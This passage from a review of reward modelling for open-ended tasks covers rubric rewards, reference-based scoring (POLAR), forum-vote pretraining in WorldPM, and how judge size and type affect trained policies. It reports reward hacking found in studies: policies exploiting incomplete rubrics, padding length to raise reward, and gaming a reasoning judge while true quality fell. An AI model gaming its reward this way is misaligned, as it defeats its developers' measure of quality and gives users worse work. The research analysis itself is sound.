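*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses rubrics to train policies on tasks without a simple automatic check. A language model writes each rubric from the question and a reference answer. It must classify critical facts and safety checks as essential, key reasoning as important, and style as optional, with a separate category for common mistakes. Rubrics written this way favour correctness over taste, so they suit medical questions better than short stories.

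The evidence for such rewards is strongest where answers have factual content. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions gave better results than using either alone.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, improved on the usual sum of points. They note that responses with different strengths can get the same total, and that fixed weights don't reflect how well a criterion separates the responses being compared. If every story is in the first person, for example, a criterion that checks for first person can't help rank them. Their method estimates quality from the whole pattern of verdicts, much as exam designers estimate ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. A 4B policy trained this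 way scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with a standard method, on average across medical, science and general rubric tests.

The method assumes that meeting any criterion is evidence of higher quality. This is reasonable for "gives the correct dose", but for "uses vivid language" it fails with readers who prefer spare prose. No set of weights can satisfy both those readers and the ones who prefer vivid language.

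OpenRubrics, a project on generating rubrics automatically, produced RubricRM, an 8B system in which one model writes the rubric and another applies it. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, RubricRM scored 66.0% on PPE's instruction-following pairs, eight points above any other model in the comparison. On Arena votes it scored 63.8%, two points below the 8B model they had trained with ordinary analyses and reinforcement learning. A rubric seemed to help most where the user had already stated the criteria, but RubricRM had no such lead on RewardBench 2's instruction-following questions.

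The quality of the criteria also matters. When Liu and colleagues had Gemma 2, the base of their 27B model, write its own principles for judging RewardBench's hard chat pairs, its accuracy rose from 59.1% to 64.0%. Filtered principles from GPT-4o raised it to 68.0%. But the filter kept only principles that had led GPT-4o to the labelled answer, so the labels influenced the test. On instruction-following pairs, the filtered principles added just over one percentage point.

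Critics often object that rubrics reward whatever is easy to put into words. The lighthouse rubric has no criterion for a distinctive voice or a well-timed joke, so a story gets no credit for either. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, warns that policies can exploit incomplete rubrics, so a higher rubric score may not mean a better response. Rubrics probably leave out the most when judging taste, since Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria miss more of what people prefer in creative writing than in mathematics or code.

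Developers can reduce this problem by learning the criteria from people's choices. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trains a rubric writer and a judge on preference pairs, with a reward when the judge's verdict matches the label. This training favors criteria that help predict preferences, even ones nobody would have thought to include. The trained system still performed only modestly on WritingPreferenceBench, where the labels came from annotators whose preferences were not in its training data.

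Grading by degree can also record more about a story's qualities than yes-or-no verdicts. *Writer-R1* (2026) gives each criterion a whole-number score up to a maximum, then divides the total by the highest possible total. A story can get three points out of five for its language, so the score can distinguish fairly vivid prose from very vivid prose, although a judge still has to tell them apart.

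### Scoring closeness to a reference answer

A developer can supply a good response instead of describing one. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* introduces POLAR, a reward model that scores how closely a response resembles a reference.

POLAR learns this from responses by many different language models. For each prompt, the researchers take two responses from one language model and one from another. The reward model uses one of the first model's responses as a reference and learns to score that model's other response above the second model's. Nobody has to judge which response is best, because the labels depend only on which model wrote each response, and the researchers know that.

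POLAR first learns to recognise differences, and the reference then sets the standard for ranking responses. It is trained in this order because any standard can have an opposite that reverses the order of the responses, so no general training stage could teach a single correct ranking. This applies directly to taste, since some people want a playful birthday message and others want a solemn one.

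A second stage brings in human preferences. People rank three responses to a prompt from best to worst. The best one, A, becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second, B, above the third, C. The predicted probability that B beats C is

$$P(B \succ C \mid A) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A,B) - r(A,C)\big)$$

where r(A, B) is the score for B when A is the reference. The formula is the same as Bradley and Terry's, except that each score now depends on the example as well as the response.

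The 7B version scored 81.0% on science and technical tasks, compared with 54.8% for leading earlier reward models, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. Unlike the other methods, it improved taste judgments about as much as checkable ones. Its average lead over the fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a model ten times its size, was only 5.8 points, so the gains of more than 25 points are not typical of the whole comparison.

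A reference gives the reward model information that scalar models usually lack, so these gains can't all come from the training method. In mathematics, the reference may contain the right answer, so the model can judge a response partly by comparing the two results. DeepSeek-GRM also did better on verifiable tasks when it had reference answers, without POLAR's special training.

In creative writing, the reference answer shows the judge which kind of writing to favour. If the reference is a quiet story about a lighthouse keeper, a comic story about one may score poorly, even though many readers would prefer it. With a comic reference, the comic story could score higher than the quiet one. Mathematical answers don't have this problem, since correct solutions should reach the same result however they are written.

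### Predicting taste or setting a standard for it

A method that makes taste more predictable should better predict the choices of people who had no part in setting the standard. Arena votes are the best test of this in these studies, and they show little benefit. DeepSeek-GRM needed 32 judgments and a filter to reach 67.2%, below the 68.3% of the scalar model with the same base. Skywork AI's reward model, trained directly on Arena votes, did slightly better than either. So far, training on votes from the people whose choices are being predicted has worked at least as well as having a reward model reason about what people might like.

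Rubrics and references can instead turn an open question of taste into a narrower one with a stated answer. Once a developer has decided that vividness counts for one point in ten, or has chosen the quiet story as the example, reward models can apply that standard consistently and people can inspect it. Accuracy against labels based on the same standard may then rise substantially, because disagreement between readers no longer limits it. This is a real improvement for a magazine with a house style, but in a general chatbot it replaces the users' taste with the developer's.

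When the reference is a user's favourite response, it also gives the reward model information about that person's taste, which can help the model predict choices that differ from the majority's. Part of POLAR's gain on creative writing could come from this, because in its fine-tuning data the same ranking supplies both the reference and the label. Researchers could test this by swapping references between people. If accuracy stayed high with a stranger's favourite as the reference, the model would have learned something about good writing that many readers share. A drop to the level of a model with no reference would mean that the gain had come from knowing one reader's taste.

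## What the split means when a reward model trains another model

A reward model's accuracy on a test of taste only roughly predicts how good a policy it will train. A larger reward model could rank a fixed set of stories no better than a smaller one and still be harder for a policy to exploit. A reward model could also score higher on the test but push a policy towards stories that few people enjoy. Researchers have trained policies with reward models of different sizes, and larger ones have helped with writing and chat more than the flat curves in *WorldPM* would suggest, although language models did nearly all the judging.

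### What forum votes add to curated labels

Developers would normally fine-tune a model like WorldPM-72B on curated labels before using it. Wang and colleagues tested whether the forum votes still help after that step. They fine-tuned a 72B model on three collections of preference pairs, with and without training on the forum votes first. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy without and then with the forum votes, corrected for length and formatting:

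| Curated pairs | MBPP-Plus | MATH (PPE) | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000) | 70.5 → 78.8 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 75.0 → 79.5 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 65.1 → 66.9 |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 82.3 → 82.4 | 79.4 → 83.0 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

With HelpSteer2, the forum votes added 8.3 points on programming and 7.2 on mathematics, but only 1.9 on Arena votes. The paper reports gains as percentages of the starting score, so it lists the programming gain as 11.72%.

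Because raters disagree, measured accuracy understates the gain on taste. If they split three to one on a typical Arena pair, a 1.9-point gain in measured accuracy would correspond to a 3.8-point gain in agreement with the majority, still only about half the gain on programming or mathematics.

Still, training on the forum votes improved taste results with all three collections, even though loss on the taste tests had levelled off early in the scaling runs. The model may have learned something about taste from the votes that only showed once curated labels had corrected its other tendencies. It is unclear whether the later votes helped, because the taste results fluctuated a lot when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model saved after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs.

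Replacing HelpSteer2 with RLHFlow as the source of curated labels, without any forum votes, raised accuracy on Arena votes by 3.4 points. Adding forum votes to any of the three collections raised it by less. RLHFlow has over 100 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2 and a different mix of them, so this comparison can't separate the effects of quantity and quality.

### Training a policy with the result

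Wang and colleagues also trained two 72B reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one of them starting from the forum-trained model. They then used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same company, and scored the resulting policies on in-house tests:

| In-house test | Without forum votes | With forum votes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 56.6 | 64.5 | 7.9 |
| Instruction following | 61.2 | 66.2 | 5.0 |
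| Creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 | 4.6 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 | 2.3 |
| Open question answering | 70.3 | 71.4 | 1.1 |

Creative writing gained twice as much as mathematics, the opposite of what one would expect from the fine-tuning results. The paper's abstract gives the in-house gains as 4% to 8%, but only the first three rows fit that range.

The developer ran this comparison on its own tests, and the paper doesn't report the number of prompts or any repeat run. The tests follow Arena Hard's method, so a language model judged the stories. If that judge had Arena Hard's instructions, it was told to look for concise answers, which a reward model trained on the forum votes also learns to prefer. Scores on public benchmarks rose less, from 91.1 to 93.1 on Arena Hard and from 90.9 to 91.0 on AlpacaEval. Both reward models had 72 billion parameters, so the result is evidence that training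 on the forum votes helps, but not that a larger reward model does.

A small change in a reward model can have a large effect on a policy because of how reinforcement learning uses the scores. The algorithm here, GRPO, converts the score of each response to a prompt into an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where rᵢ is the response's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. Responses with positive advantages become more likely.

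Suppose the policy writes four birthday messages of about equal quality, and the reward model scores the two plain ones 1.02 and the two gushing ones 1.00. Subtracting the mean of 1.01 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.01 gives the plain messages an advantage of 1 and the gushing ones −1. Scores of 3 and 1 would have produced the same advantages. On a fixed test, such a slight preference would rarely decide a pair, because other differences would outweigh it. In training, it can push the policy as hard as a strong preference would, provided it is consistent. The policy's writing gets better if readers share the preference and worse if they don't.

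### Larger judges train better storytellers

In their creative-writing experiment, Raychev and colleagues, at the company SynthLabs and Stanford University, varied the size of the reward model directly. Their generative reward models, or judges, had learned from a 32B reference judge. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts conflicted, the researchers discarded the pair. Otherwise, they used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy's weights to make the winning story more likely relative to the losing one.

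Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of the policy's stories. They had the reference judge compare the samples and converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

A 4B policy trained with judges that gave only a verdict reached a peak rating of 1488 with the 4B judge, 1549 with the 8B judge and 1719 with the 14B judge. At those ratings, the reference judge should prefer the policy trained with the 14B judge to the one trained with the 4B judge about 79% of the time. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first also tended to train better policies as they got larger, but less steadily, with a peak of 1507 for the 8B judge and 1451 for the 14B judge.

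On LitBench, small verdict-only models predicted readers' votes about as well as larger ones, but in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, judges across a similar range of sizes trained policies of very different quality. This is the clearest sign that size can help even when test scores stay flat. However, the two studies measure different things. Raychev and colleagues' judges were learning to copy a larger model, and the bigger judges may simply have been better at copying it.

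The study also helps in deciding whether to put more of a budget into the judge or the policy. In a line fitted to all 16 combinations of policy, judge size and judge type, doubling the size of a verdict-only judge is associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the size of the policy it trains with a gain of 176. With verdict-only judges, an 8B policy trained by a 4B judge averaged 1645 over its five best snapshots, compared with 1513 for a 4B policy trained by an 8B judge. With reasoning judges, the 4B policy with the 8B judge scored higher, at 1488 compared with 1402. Raychev and colleagues warn against treating these pairings as equal budgets, because a judge that writes out its reasoning takes far more computation than its parameter count suggests. They also trained each combination only once.

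### More accurate judges, worse policies

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge on held-out pairs of human stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. Yet the verdict-only judges trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings, by an average of 126 points; the exception was the smallest policy. In five of the eight, the 95% interval for the gap lies entirely above zero, but these intervals account only for chance in the stored comparisons, not for variation between training runs.

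Accuracy was also a poor guide to choosing between checkpoints of the same judge. For a 4B reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

In one run, a policy learned to raise its rating by the reasoning judge that trained it, while its rating by the reference judge fell. Between steps 320 and 460, the first rating rose from 1808 to 1972 and the second dropped from 803 to 501. Policies trained by reasoning judges lost 130 points on average between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained by verdict-only judges.

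Two judges with the same accuracy can harm a policy by different amounts. Suppose each gets 20 of 100 test pairs wrong. If one judge's errors follow no pattern, the policy can't learn much from them. But if the other's errors all favour stories that begin with a storm, the policy will learn to begin with a storm. That judge will then be wrong more often than it was on the test, because more of the stories it scores will begin that way. Raychev and colleagues show mathematically that the effect of an error depends on which pair the judge gets wrong, but they lack the data to check whether this explains their results.

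Reasoning itself may not explain the difference between the judges. The verdict-only judges learned by imitating labels and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so the comparison changes the training method as well as the use of reasoning. The reference judge is also a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share some preferences with the verdict-only judges.

As a check, the researchers gave a different judge, a 235B Qwen3 model, 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy at their best. It preferred stories from policies with verdict-only judges in 42 pairs, or 52.5% (95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%). These policies won 17 of 40 pairs with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges, whereas the reference judge's ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82%, respectively. Both sets of figures are uncertain, but the difference suggests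 that part of the advantage reflects the reference judge's own taste.

High ratings also came with repetition. When both policy and judge had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge opened 94% of its stories with the same line at its peak. Each comparison involves stories for a single prompt, so the policy isn't penalized for repeating a line across prompts, but someone who asked it for ten stories would soon notice.

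### Reward models from 7B to 72B at Nvidia

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared scalar reward models over almost the same range of sizes as the WorldPM experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 82,000 preference pairs, mostly from HelpSteer2 and its successor. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose with model size, from 92.0% at 7 billion parameters to 93.2% at 14 billion, 93.6% at 32 billion and 95.2% at 72 billion.

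They then used each reward model to train the same 7B policy. The 72B reward model produced the best policy on Arena Hard with style control. The 7B one's policy did noticeably better without style control than with it, because, as its training curves show, it raised its reward by writing longer responses. Response lengths stayed much more stable under the 72B reward model. In the longest-lasting of three runs with the 7B reward model, style control lowered the policy's Arena Hard score from 50.8 to 45.8. For an 8B policy trained with the 72B reward model, the best score fell only from 91.0 to 89.4. These two policies started from different models, so only part of the difference between the drops comes from the reward model.

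A test on fixed pairs, such as a collection of Arena votes, can miss this benefit of size. When a reward model gives longer responses higher scores, a policy trained on those scores learns to write longer responses, but the responses in the test stay the same. Two reward models could match the same share of votes and still differ in how much a policy can raise its score by padding.

The smaller reward model also made training less stable. One of the 7B runs collapsed after only 350 steps. Changing how the algorithm averaged its losses and limiting extreme rewards extended this to 950 steps. The 72B model worked about as well without these measures. The policy it trained scored about three percentage points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while scores on code stayed within one point.

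All this is evidence for larger reward models, but not for training them on forum votes first. Wang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one reward model from WorldPM-72B and another from the ordinary Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The WorldPM one did better early in fine-tuning, but the Qwen one caught up and finished ahead, scoring 95.2% on RewardBench compared with 94.1%. Most of the difference came from the adversarial chat questions, where the Qwen one scored 89.7% and the WorldPM one 86.4%.

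This conflicts less with the fine-tuning results in *WorldPM* than it seems to. With UltraFeedback, which is about the size of Nvidia's collection, the forum votes also lowered accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary and adversarial chat questions. The large gains were on PPE's correctness sets, which Nvidia's comparison did not include. The ordinary model also had general training in following instructions, which may have given it an advantage in chat. For a developer with tens of thousands of good labels, the benefit of the forum votes seems to depend on whether the reward model must judge correctness.

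### Who should judge what

Developers can now reward a policy for some qualities without a model trained on preferences. They can automatically test code and match answers to a key, look up factual claims, and compare responses with a reference where one exists. No such check exists for style or creativity, so Wang and colleagues conclude that developers need reward models most where scale helped least. Wang and colleagues therefore expect progress on taste to come more from better annotation and better ways of modelling preferences than from additional pre-training data.

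They are less clear about what better annotation would involve. They want preference models to depend less on a few raters' views and to learn from natural choices instead of conscious labelling. But forum votes are natural choices made by a great many people, and those votes helped least with taste.

Nvidia's experience supports the first part of the argument. Wang, Lee and colleagues removed mathematics and competitive programming from the stage in which a reward model trained the policy, and left them to automatic checks in later stages. In early experiments, including the mathematics prompts had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, also fell during the reward-model stage, partly because the qualities being rewarded could conflict with strict rules in a prompt. Later training included automatic checks of instruction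 following, and the 8B model finished at 90.2% on IFEval, up from 70.8% before any reinforcement learning.

But automatic checks cover less than the argument assumes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes using programs to check logic, code and instruction following, but a language model to check answers in science and mathematics. In a test over 450 training steps, checking with the language model did 2.0% better on average than using a standard program for comparing mathematical answers, so a learned judge can be useful even when there is an answer key.

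Responses to open-ended requests also contain facts. Suppose a user asks for a speech for a colleague's retirement, and the policy writes a warm, funny one that gives the wrong year for the company's founding. No unit test covers the speech, so the policy will be penalized for the error only if its judge detects it. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, treats this kind of correctness as a prerequisite for everything else in general-purpose training, because a polished response can still mislead the user. The WorldPM gains on checkable judgments therefore remain useful outside mathematics and code.

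The claim that scale helps least on taste holds for predicting people's choices on fixed pairs, but it needs qualifying for training. The larger judges at SynthLabs and Nvidia produced better-rated policies. At Nvidia, at least part of the reason was that the policy got less extra reward for longer responses.

### How recent models reward open-ended writing

Recent technical reports mostly still describe automatic checks for some tasks and learned judges for others, but several describe a move away from the scalar reward models that Wang and colleagues scaled up. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the biggest change. DeepSeek still uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, but for the rest it has replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which judges responses using rubrics. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the policy both to write and to judge.

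Because DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own judge, the judge is as large as the policy and needs no separate pre-training. The larger version of the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. DeepSeek claims better performance from a minimal set of varied human annotations, but its description of the method doesn't compare it with a scalar reward model. The judge may also share the policy's blind spots.

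Zhipu combines rules, scalar-style reward models and generative ones, because each has a different weakness. Rules cover only what a program can express. *GLM-5* describes the scalar-style models as efficient and consistent but easier for a policy to exploit, and the generative ones as harder to exploit but more variable. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes using a generative reward model to compare each response with a fixed reference, and subtracting a penalty for length.

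Nvidia also replaced its 72B scalar reward model with a generative one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites earlier findings that generative reward models generalize better and reduce the risk of exploitation. Its judge is a 235B Qwen3 model that Nvidia trained on HelpSteer3, some safety data, and part of a collection of 140,000 Arena preferences. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge, which reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them.

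That choice is in tension with Raychev and colleagues' finding that reasoning judges usually trained worse policies. Their largest trained judge had 14 billion parameters and they studied only stories, so the result may not apply to a 235B judge of general conversation. To control length, Nvidia also adds a length adjustment and a bonus for concise responses of good quality, neither of which it needed with the 72B scalar model.

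Reasoning judges also take more computing power to run. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) points out that scoring responses now takes substantial computing power, as writing them and updating the policy already did. Nvidia's newer method compares every pair of responses to a prompt, so a generative model has to write 28 analyses for eight responses, while a scalar model produces eight scores. If total computing power is fixed, a larger judge therefore means fewer training steps or fewer responses per step.

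Zhipu's approach to annotation comes closest to what Wang and colleagues recommend. Zhipu has skilled people write responses as examples of style and quality, because policies trained only on model-written text tend to become verbose and formulaic. The shared opening line in the SynthLabs stories is an extreme case of this problem. Expert examples add human judgment without millions more votes, though none of these reports measures how much the examples contribute.

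Wang and colleagues left open how developers should combine a learned judge with automatic checks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines them to train a model that predicts how software will respond to an AI agent's actions. A language model scores each prediction out of 25 on a rubric. For some of the data, a program also checks whether the prediction is correct and gives it 0 or 25. The rubric score gets nine times the weight of the program's score. If the final score is a weighted average, a prediction with 20 points on the rubric gets 20.5 when it passes the check and 18 when it fails. The check is meant to stop the model being trained from exploiting the judge, but failing it would lower the score by only 2.5 points, which a higher rubric score could offset.

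Other researchers question whether developers need a separate reward model for taste. *OPERA* (2026) rewards mathematical answers that match the key. For creative writing, it combines a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model with the policy's own assessment. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, first tried rewarding a policy for its confidence in its own writing, but the policy collapsed into predictable text with little content. They then rewarded text that a specialist version of the model found more likely than a general one did, with a correction that depends on how probable the text already was. This improved results on several writing benchmarks without human labels or an outside judge. Researchers still need a judge to tell whether the policy's writing improved, and any bias in that judge will distort the reported scores instead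 of the training.
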